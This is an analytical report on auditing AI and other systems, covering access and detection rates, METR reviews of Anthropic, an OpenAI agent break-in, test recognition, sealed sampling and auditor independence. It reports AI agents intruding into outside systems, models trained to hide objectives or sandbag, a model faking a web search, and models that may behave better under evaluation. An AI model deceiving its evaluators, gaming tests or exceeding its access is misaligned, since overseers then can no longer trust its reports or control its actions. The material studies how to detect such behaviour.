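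Facebook's privacy programme passed in a similar way. In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the company to get an independent assessment of the programme every two years. PricewaterhouseCoopers reached favourable conclusions in all its assessments. Its third report covered February 2015 to February 2017 and found the controls effective enough to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' privacy. In December 2015, Facebook had learned that an app developer had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook later estimated that the developer might have obtained data on up to 87 million people.

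PwC tested Facebook's controls against a description of the programme that Facebook's managers had written, so the assessment could miss any control the description left out. The FTC's 2019 settlement with Facebook, which included a $5 billion penalty, now requires assessors to gather facts, take samples and run tests themselves. They may not rely primarily on what management tells them.

### Measuring what access is worth

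In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much an audit improves when the auditor gets more access, data or computing power. They simulated the auditor with a *probe*, a small neural network trained to do one audit task. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could access, how many queries it could make and how large it was, using size to represent computing power. They ran every combination 64 times.

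| Task | Models audited | Queries | Size of probe (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect a substituted answer | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect a lie | 4 large language models | 100 to 3,000 per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

The classifiers here output yes or no. At the lowest access level, the probe received only that answer. It then received the numerical score behind the answer, followed by the model's three hidden layers, which hold its intermediate values, starting with the layer nearest the output. For the language models, the probe first received the text of the reply, then a summary of the probabilities the model had assigned to its words, and finally up to six hidden layers.

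#### Fairness gaps

The fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. A tool that selects 50 percent of men and 40 percent of women has a gap of 0.10. Larger probes reduced the average error in estimating this gap by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. Wider access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. With 100 queries and a large probe, the yes-or-no answers alone gave quite accurate estimates.

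More data can replace access in this task because the gap is defined by the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see. Similarly, an auditor under Local Law 144 would probably gain more from complete applicant records than from the vendor's source code.

#### Substituted answers

In the second task, the developer cheats by answering the auditor's input with the model's response to a similar input that gets the opposite answer. For example, a vendor might return the result for a similar man's CV whenever an auditor submits a woman's.

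Goyal and colleagues score the probe by *AUROC*, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen dishonest response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. A probe given only the yes-or-no answers stayed at about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. The score behind the answer added 0.08 on average, and the last hidden layer added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first layer, nearest the input, added another 0.05. More queries helped little beyond about 100 per model.

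In this case, no amount of data made up for a lack of access. A developer could also try to fake the internal values, but faking many layers consistently is harder than changing one answer.

This result shows a weakness in the AI Act's rule that a notified body may examine the model only after other means have failed. The rule makes sense for a fairness gap, which queries can measure. But if a maker substitutes answers, the query results may look normal and give the notified body no reason to request the model.

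#### Lies

The third task used replies from four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and then gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. The probe's input did not include the instruction to deceive.

Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Increasing the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 raised AUROC by about 0.17 without access to hidden layers and 0.06 with it. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger raised AUROC by at most 0.035.

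AUROC can be converted into a detection rate if we assume that the probe's scores for lies and for honest replies are each normally distributed, with the same spread. The figures in the table are for a probe that flags 5 percent of honest replies, assuming that 70 percent of all replies are honest.

| What the probe had | AUROC | Lies detected | Unflagged replies that are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
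| 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 0.90 | 57% | 84% |
| 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.92 | 63% | 86% |
| 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.98 | 90% | 96% |
| 3,000 transcripts, all layers, a new kind of lie | 0.67 | 15% | 72% |

On average, thirty times as much data did not quite make up for the missing layer, although for Mistral's model more data could make up for the missing layers. With only the text of the replies, AUROC ranged from 0.78 for Mistral's model to 0.91 for Google's Gemma.

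The last row shows how the probes did on kinds of lies that were not in their training data, such as a model denying that it knows an answer because the user has stated a harmful purpose. On one of these kinds, two of the probes did no better than guessing. Adding training transcripts usually made the results slightly worse, probably because the probes learned details specific to the kind of lie they were trained on. An auditor with full access can therefore still miss most violations if it trained its tools on other kinds of violation.

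Real auditors may do better or worse than these figures. Goyal and colleagues note that other methods might achieve more with the same resources. But they trained every probe on examples with known answers, and an auditor rarely has thousands of replies already labelled as lies. The first two tasks also used tiny models and synthetic data, so they are better evidence of which resource matters than of how large its effect would be in a commercial system.

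### Searching for a planted objective

Human auditors have faced a similar test. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The aim was to exploit flaws in *reward models*, the automated graders that developers use in training. The researchers first trained the model on invented research about these flaws, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of the flaws, and it also exploited others that were only described in the research.

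Four teams had three days to find the model's objective, without knowing how the researchers had trained the model. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

Goyal and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that access matters. The evidence is suggestive but weak. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it was the query-only team. The training data also contained the invented research, so a team that searched the data could find a description of the flaws. A real model might acquire a bad objective that no document describes.

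Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and employs many of the researchers, later gave the same problem to AI agents. It reported in July 2025 that a single agent found the objective in 13 percent of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42 percent. Because the researchers had planted the flaw, they could calculate a detection rate, which is impossible in an ordinary audit.

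In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained several models, some of which deliberately did badly on tests, and a second team tried to identify those. The second team could not do so reliably, even with access to the models' internals. Training the models on a correct demonstration brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so an auditor could wrongly conclude that they had also been underperforming deliberately.

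### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside assessors of frontier AI companies work with whatever access they can negotiate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models, on different terms each time. Anthropic supplied unredacted drafts, an internal review, written answers and interviews with staff for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), it answered more than two dozen questions and provided an unredacted report, including five passages it withheld from the public.

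METR had less access in October 2026, when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) on *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's case consists of eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe hidden misalignment across many situations is very unlikely.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They could judge whether the argument was coherent, but because the review was documents-only, they could not rerun tests or search the logs.

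METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on the effectiveness of the safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. If Anthropic would have written an equally reassuring report about a more dangerous model, the report should barely change a reader's estimate of the risk. METR's agreement therefore depended largely on what it already believed about the models' abilities.

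The limited extra access let Jurkovic and colleagues see examples in the internal version of the report that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR had extensive non-public data for another part of the same report, on AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models covered was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The two reviews cover different risks, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of access. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's February report on automated research and had also accepted the conclusion but found the support for it inadequate. Counting only the overall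 conclusions of the May, October and November reviews would give three passes out of three.

Preparing logs for an auditor can reveal faults before the auditor reads the logs. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had got into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling material for METR in August came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar or greater severity.

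An auditor could read every log and still have no agreed criterion for a pass. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature. Companies do not make standardised safety claims that someone could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control.

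### The inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigators' findings and the terms on which they worked.

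The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and answered seven agreed questions, including one that OpenAI had asked to add. The topics included which models took part, how they cooperated and whether they hid their actions. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of the company's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. It also excluded events after 13 July, when agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems.

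The investigators could not query the main model involved. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could ask for data but could not retrieve it from the company's systems themselves.

For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts of individual agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out that this set was incomplete, and for the third visit OpenAI provided more, bringing the total to about 1,300. With wider access, the investigators were able to correct earlier mistakes. For example, they had taken "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages for a stage in a project, and on the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name.

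They also checked whether the new data was complete. They drew 100 messages at random from the agents' main message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 percent of the board's activity. An auditor who accepts the company's selection of records without such a check can't know how many faults are in the records left out.

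There was so much material that reading it became the harder problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI to have AI agents do much of the analysis. The agents made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. In the formula above, the larger set of transcripts raised v, but nobody knows how much q fell.

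Goyal and colleagues criticise the limits on the inquiry and call it the only external investigation, but OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the company also brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. METR and Redwood gave no overall verdict on OpenAI's safety, so their report is neither a pass nor a fail. It provides good evidence of what the agents did in one week of July, but almost none of whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

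### Why companies limit access

Companies object to wider access mainly because they want to protect trade secrets and personal data. Goyal and colleagues accept that the danger is real. They cite research showing that query access alone may be enough to work out some of a model's design, extract parts of its training data, or train a rival model on its answers. Access to the parameters is riskier, because anyone who copies them has a copy of the model.

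Security can also justify secrecy about safeguards. Anthropic's August report describes some weaknesses in its monitoring only in the unredacted version, to keep the details out of search engines and the training data of future models. Earlier in 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking that monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which the company has since fixed. Publishing the rest would have helped anyone, human or AI, who wanted to evade the monitoring.

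These reasons for withholding evidence apply more strongly to the public than to an auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest using AI to summarise records that the company can't share directly. They note that financial auditors already handle confidential information under controlled conditions. Some AI developers have begun to give outside assessors longer-term access inside the company.

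If the auditor sees everything but can publish little, readers have to take more on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see from the table how much is missing, but they can't check whether the missing evidence supports the conclusions.

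## How the audited system can differ from the one in use

Even an auditor with full access examines only one version of a system, on one set of cases, over a limited period. The public encounters later versions, applied to other cases and often built into a larger product. Readers of an accurate audit report can therefore still draw wrong conclusions about the system in use.

*Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) treats compliance as a failure rate that holds only under stated conditions. A company might claim that version 3.1 of its CV-sorting software, with its current settings, mishandles fewer than 5 percent of applications from a stated mix of jobs, and that this will hold for the next 50,000 applications. An auditor tests the claim at a stated level of confidence. If the company changes the software, the 50,000 applications run out or monitoring shows too many failures, the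 claim lapses and a fallback, such as human review, takes over. An ordinary certificate states neither a failure rate nor the mix of cases it covers.

### Test cases and real use

Software can handle one kind of case well and another badly, so its overall failure rate depends on the mix of cases. Suppose the maker of the CV-sorting software declares that nine in ten applications are for shop jobs, when only half are.

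| Kind of application | Failure rate | Declared share | Real share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop jobs | 2% | 90% | 50% |
| Specialist jobs | 12% | 10% | 50% |
| All applications | | 3% fail | 7% fail |

An auditor who samples from the declared mix will find a failure rate of about 3 percent, below the 5 percent limit, although the software mishandles 7 percent of real applications. deVadoss shows that this error can't exceed the share of cases declared as the wrong kind, multiplied by the difference between the highest and lowest failure rates. Here the maximum error is 40 percent of 10 percentage points, or 4 points.

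A company that declares its own mix of cases has a reason to overstate the share of easy ones. In a simulation of 500 deployments, 421 had a real failure rate above the limit. Their average chance of certification was 0.2 percent when the company declared the mix honestly and 46 percent when it declared the most profitable mix. A large enough penalty for the difference between the declared and real mix lowered the chance to about 0.2 percent again, but a regulator could impose this penalty only if it could see the real cases.

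Auditors also have good reasons to choose unusual cases. Difficult ones show how a system fails under pressure, but they are a poor guide to how often it fails. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. One method used prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other replayed a representative sample of recent conversations, with the new model writing a fresh reply to the user's last message. For types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, the difficult prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change 54 percent of the time, which is close to chance, while replay did so 92 percent of the time.

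Replay predicted exact rates less well. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. Its worst forecast was for a fault in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the replay set-up and the real product, and engineers may be able to fix those differences.

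Outside auditors rarely have recent conversations to replay. When the OpenAI researchers used WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.8 for recent private data. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found errors about 37 times larger for the faults most closely tied to agents (AI that carries out tasks with tools). Old public chats are therefore somewhat useful for auditing a chatbot, but much less useful for auditing an agent.

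### One component and the whole system

An auditor may test only the AI model, though the product also includes databases, other software and people. Suppose one component of a hiring system extracts facts from CVs, a second scores them and a third matches the scores to vacancies. Each fails in 2 percent of cases, which is within a 5 percent limit. If the errors are independent and any one of them makes the final result wrong, the whole system fails in 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9 percent, of cases. The system therefore exceeds the limit even though every component passed.

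The whole system can also be better than its parts, for instance if recruiters catch most of the software's mistakes. Testing the scoring model alone can't show whether the whole is better or worse. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating an assessment of one part as enough to judge the risk of the whole.

Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed the literature on audits that extend beyond the model. They screened 4,259 documents and found 58 that qualified. Nearly two thirds of these proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one. They searched the literature in November 2024, so the review does not cover audits published since.

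Davis and colleagues sort the audits by the connections they examine. Some follow data between components of a single system, for example to see whether formatting errors in patient records distort a diagnosis. Others look at how a system fits its surroundings, such as how doctors use its advice when deciding whom to treat first. A third group covers several AI systems working together, as when a language model summarises records for a separate program that predicts risk. Audits in this group usually assessed the supplier's model and the finished application separately, and the companies behind them rarely worked together to trace a fault from one to the other.

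Even in this selected group, many documents presented measurements of a model as results for a system. One claimed to audit systems for classifying skin cancer but measured only the model's accuracy, such as the share of cancers it detected. Only 10 percent of the documents assessed whether components were compatible, and 7 percent whether someone had clear authority over the system's decisions. Most of the audits also lacked an external, independent auditor, often because only insiders could access the necessary parts.

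Davis and colleagues recommend that AI auditors learn from aviation, which has required audits of system integration for decades. Their opening example shows that a regime of required audits can still fail. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after Boeing changed the control software without adequate review and did not train pilots to counter its errors.

### Changes after the audit

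AI companies update their products far more often than auditors re-examine them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks" because the model, the surrounding software or the users have changed. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions no longer apply.

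Small risks from updates add up quickly. In the earlier example, 96 percent of the systems that passed the stronger audit complied. If each monthly update has a 3 percent chance of pushing a compliant system out of compliance, and nobody corrects the problem, only about 67 percent of the passed systems will comply a year later, though all of them will still have the same certificate.

A system's behaviour can change considerably even between model releases. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT and found that the median variation while one model was in service was larger than the median change from one model to the next. OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during these periods, so the model itself may not be the cause. Whatever the cause, the system in use may behave differently from the one audited.

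#### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment only after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that was not foreseen in the initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Recital 128 gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. Its wording is broader than the definition because it includes changes that "may affect" compliance.

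The Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after sale. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, which shows the text before the 2026 amendments, a change to such a system is not substantial if the maker determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. A maker that describes a wide range of future changes at the start can therefore avoid some later assessments.

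*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) shows how uncertain the boundary of a "substantial modification" is. The paper belongs to a series from the think tank CERRE that companies including Apple and Microsoft support. In its main example, a retailer buys software for ranking job applicants, then uses it to judge existing staff for promotion and adds an analysis of video recordings. If the original assessment did not anticipate these changes, they are probably a substantial modification. The retailer would then become the legal provider and have to get the changed system assessed.

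Other changes in the example are harder to classify. The retailer might retrain the software on the past year's applications, which could shift its accuracy for different groups, or the vendor might replace the underlying language model with a newer version. The retailer might also change the cutoff for interviews through a settings page. This requires no new code, but in the earlier example, moving the cutoff from the top half of applicants to the top tenth lowered the impact ratio from 0.85 to about 0.7. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on how to classify such changes.

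The legal test also applies to each system separately. Schnurr describes a hospital where one program rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that rating to determine when to raise an alarm afterwards. The first program's maker recalibrates it on newer data, under a plan declared in advance. The ratings improve, but the second program's alarm thresholds depended on the old ratings, so its alarms may get worse although nobody has changed it. Neither maker has substantially modified its product, and both assessments remain valid.

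Even when the Act does require a new assessment, the maker of hiring software does it alone, as it did the first one.

#### Expiry and repeated audits

deVadoss would count every change to the declared configuration as a substantial modification. This would remove the uncertainty, but at the price of many more audits. The paper also criticises the Act for setting no expiry. That is true of a maker's self-assessment, but a notified body's certificate lasts at most four or five years. Such a limit does little for software that changes monthly.

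More frequent audits give bad versions more chances to pass. In one simulation, a company brings its system back for certification 24 times. On average, 70 percent of the versions have an acceptable failure rate of 2 percent, and the rest have a rate of exactly 5 percent, the lowest that counts as too high. If the auditor accepts a 5 percent risk of error each time, 94 percent of the acceptable versions pass, but at least one bad version also passes in 23 percent of the simulated histories. If the auditor halves the accepted risk at each return, a bad version passes in only 1 percent of the histories, but only 21 percent of the acceptable versions pass.

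Monitoring between audits detects large changes more reliably than smaller ones. When the simulated failure rate jumped from 2 to 20 percent, the monitor always raised an alarm, after 55 cases on average. When the rate rose only to 8 percent, still above the limit, the monitor raised an alarm within the next 1,000 cases in 45 percent of runs.

### Systems that recognise a test

A system can also behave differently because it is being tested. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust of two Volkswagen diesel cars on the road. The cars emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, although they met the limit in the laboratory. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen's software detected official tests and ran the emissions controls fully only during them. The company said that about 11 million cars worldwide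 had such software. Repeating the laboratory test, however carefully, would not have exposed the problem.

deVadoss describes the effect on an audit with two numbers. The system recognises a share *d* of the tests, and its failure rate on those tests is lower by a fraction *ε*. If its true failure rate is *p*, it fails recognised tests at a rate of p(1 − ε) and the others at a rate of p. The auditor therefore measures the average:

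d × p(1 − ε) + (1 − d) × p = p(1 − dε)

If a system fails 6 percent of the time in use, but detects every test and fails 60 percent less often during tests, the auditor measures a failure rate of 2.4 percent.

The table gives the chance that such a system wrongly gets a certificate. The auditor runs 400 tests and allows at most 11 failures, the highest number that still lets the auditor conclude with 97.5 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 5 percent. The system fails 60 percent less often on tests it recognises than on tests it doesn't.

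| True failure rate | No tests recognised | Half recognised | All recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.2% | 8.7% | 74% |
| 8% | Under 0.1% | 0.5% | 37% |
| 10% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 12% |

The pass rate also rises when systems recognise the tests. Suppose 700 of 1,000 systems have a failure rate of 2 percent and the other 300 have one of 6 percent. If none recognises the tests, about 62 percent of all systems pass, and nearly all of those comply. If they all recognise every test, 92 percent pass, but only 76 percent of those comply.

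#### How often language models recognise tests

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 language models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about whether a transcript was a test. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. The newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

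The method used earlier for Goyal and colleagues' probes converts these scores into a rough value of *d*. A model that mistakes 5 percent of real conversations for tests would recognise 26 to 54 percent of the tests. At the upper end, the figures for the system with a 6 percent failure rate would be close to those in the middle column of the table.

Williams and colleagues found much higher recognition than Li and colleagues did. When asked directly, GPT-5.2 identified 98.9 to 100 percent of the transcripts from each kind of conventional test, and it mistook 5.4 percent of real conversations for tests. The difference may come from the choice of material, since many of OpenAI's tests had an obvious exam format. Both studies measure how well a model can recognize tests when asked, but a model working on a task may not assess whether it is being tested.

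#### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The size of *ε* is much less certain. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which changing models' awareness of being tested altered their safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the effect varied between models. It also cites work on openly available reasoning models, in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on the answers.

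A model can distinguish a test from real use without showing this in its written output. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models it examined represented tests and real use differently in their internal values. An auditor with access to those values can look for this difference, but finding it does not prove that it affects the model's behaviour.

Recognizing a test could even make a system look worse. Li and colleagues point out that a model may misbehave in a simulation because it concludes that its actions have no real consequences. In the formula, *ε* would then be negative, and an auditor might fail a compliant system. The 74 percent in deVadoss's example depends on an assumed value of 0.6, so it shows how serious the problem could be but doesn't measure it for any existing model.

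Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to recognise tests, but a language model may learn to do so without anyone intending it. Li and colleagues cite research in which an OpenAI model, after training aimed only at improving its abilities, began to reason about how its work would be judged. An honest company could therefore unknowingly submit a system that behaves better in an audit than in use.

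### Sealed sampling from real use

deVadoss's remedy is to audit real cases without letting the system know which ones count. Before the first case arrives, the auditor chooses at random which cases to examine, say 400 of the next 50,000 applications. The auditor then publishes an encrypted commitment to this list, which reveals nothing about the choice but makes it impossible to change the list later unnoticed. The system handles all 50,000 applications as usual. Afterwards, independent reviewers judge the 400 outcomes, and the auditor publishes the list so that others can check it against the commitment.

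The system can't distinguish sampled applications from others, so it can't treat them better. This makes the measured failure rate an unbiased estimate of the real one, and a system with a 6 percent failure rate again has only a 0.2 percent chance of being certified. The sample also comes from the real mix of cases, so a company gains nothing by declaring an easier mix. The same 400 outcomes can show whether an earlier evaluator's estimate of the failure rate was accurate.

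The method works only if someone can tell afterwards whether each outcome was right. This is easy when a program either runs or crashes. It is harder when a job applicant is rejected, because nobody will see how the applicant would have performed, so reviewers would have to judge the application afresh. The reviewers must be independent of the company, which could otherwise decide the result by controlling their judgments. The system must also be unable to detect their work while it is making decisions. Someone has to pay for the reviews, and the auditor needs access to personal data about real applicants.

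Timing is a larger obstacle because the AI Act requires an assessment before sale, while a sealed sample requires a system already in use. People would therefore experience the system's failures before the auditor counts them. According to Schnurr, the Act provides a regulated way to test high-risk systems in real-world conditions. A maker could perhaps use it to supply a limited number of real cases earlier.

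Replaying old conversations before release can partly substitute for observing the system in use. In Williams and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 classified replayed conversations as tests about as rarely as real ones. But replay can only estimate how the system behaves in cases like the old ones, and a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a replay of one million or in a sealed sample of 400.

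All of deVadoss's evidence for sealed sampling is synthetic. The calculations show what follows if the assumptions hold, but no one has yet used the method to audit a language model or a commercial product. deVadoss proposes a trial with a real software agent, in which researchers would deliberately leak to the agent which cases were in the sample and measure how much its failure rate changed. This would give a first estimate of *ε* for a working system.

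## Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor can find a breach and still leave it out of the report. In *Auditor size and audit quality*, DeAngelo (1981) therefore defined audit quality as the market's estimate of the probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Investors have to estimate this probability because they can't observe it directly.

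If an auditor finds 80 percent of breaches and reports half of those it finds, its detection rate is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. The weaker audit in the example of 1,000 systems had the same rate and passed 180 of the 300 violators. This auditor would also pass 180, but it would know that 120 of them were breaking the law.

The formula for access, v × q, assumed that auditors report everything they find. Without that assumption it needs a third factor, r, the share of discovered breaches that the auditor reports:

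detection rate = v × q × r

| | Violators found | Found violators reported | Detection rate | Predictive value of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original auditor | 80% | 50% | 40% | 79% |
| Finds every breach | 100% | 50% | 50% | 82% |
| Reports every breach it finds | 80% | 100% | 80% | 92% |

Wider access and better training mostly help auditors find a larger share of breaches. Whether an auditor reports them depends more on what it could lose by doing so, which may include the client. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades auditors' independence from 0 to 3. Grade 0 is self-review, and grade 3 requires enforceable access and an auditor appointed and paid by someone other than the audited company. The paper places most third-party audits of algorithms at grade 2, where the auditor is a separate organisation but the audited company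 pays it. Platforms under the DSA also pay their auditors, as PIP paid TÜV Rheinland.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to commission a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires a private firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and waste water, and sends its report to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to decertify firms that filed inaccurate reports.

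Plants, auditors and the regulator told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues before their experiment that the audits were unreliable (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Plants reported paying about $480 for an audit on average, but proper sampling and laboratory tests at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about $800. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

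The researchers and the regulator randomly chose about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat for a new arrangement in 2009 and 2010.

| | Ordinary arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant, at a price it negotiates | A central pool, at a flat rate of $900 |
| Checks on the auditor | Very little oversight | Unannounced repeat measurements of a random 20% of readings |
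| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, $700 to $1,050 per audit, depending on accuracy |

Staff from independent engineering colleges made the repeat measurements, called *back-checks*. They tested for the same pollutants at the same points in the plant, typically about ten days after the auditor did. Near the end of the second year they also back-checked a sample of plants under the ordinary arrangement, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare reported and independent readings in both groups.

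#### Reported and independent readings

Under the ordinary arrangement, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but back-checks found that 59 percent exceeded it. Auditors reported that 73 percent of plants were between three quarters of the limit and the limit, but the back-checks found only 19 percent in that range. An auditor inventing a number would have reason to choose one in this range, because it shows compliance without looking suspiciously good.

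The table covers all the pollutants and is derived from Duflo and colleagues' estimates. Its last two rows are upper limits, because they assume that auditors never reported a clean reading as a violation.

| | Ordinary arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors reported as within the limit | 84% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit in back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Violations that auditors reported, at most | 35% | 86% |
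| Reported passes that were real, at most | 66% | 92% |

The amount by which reported compliance exceeded real compliance fell from 29 percentage points to 5. Plants may have caused part of the original excess by running their pollution controls harder on audit days, because they knew when the auditor was coming, whereas the back-checks were unannounced. But plants in both groups knew the audit dates, so advance notice can't easily explain the difference between the groups.

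Better auditors can't explain the difference either, because some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported more violations at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them. The ordinary arrangement probably lowered both of DeAngelo's probabilities, that an auditor finds a violation and that it reports one it has found, since auditors who never take a sample are less likely to find a violation.

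Over the two years, auditors reported 83 percent of readings as within the limits under the ordinary arrangement and about 68 percent under the new one. A regulator who saw only these pass rates would have concluded that the plants under the new arrangement were dirtier.

#### Emissions

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new arrangement than in the comparison group. Nearly all the improvement was in waste water. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and limiting the influence of the most extreme 1 percent of readings reduces it to 0.11.

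The share of readings within the limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance. Most of the reduction in pollution came from the worst polluters, many of which remained above the limit. This may be because they risked the harshest penalties if audits were accurate. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. If the regulator had never acted on reports, the same reform might have made readings accurate without reducing pollution.

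#### Which part of the reform worked

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together because 473 plants were too few to test each one separately. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the effect came from random assignment, the central pool, the higher fee or the back-checks.

The accuracy bonus began a year later than the rest of the new arrangement, which gives some indication of its effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new arrangement fell during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus started. This is a comparison over time, so another change at those plants at the start of that year could have contributed. There is also tentative evidence that back-checks improve accuracy. Auditors who had recently been back-checked at a plant under the ordinary arrangement reported more accurately at such plants afterwards.

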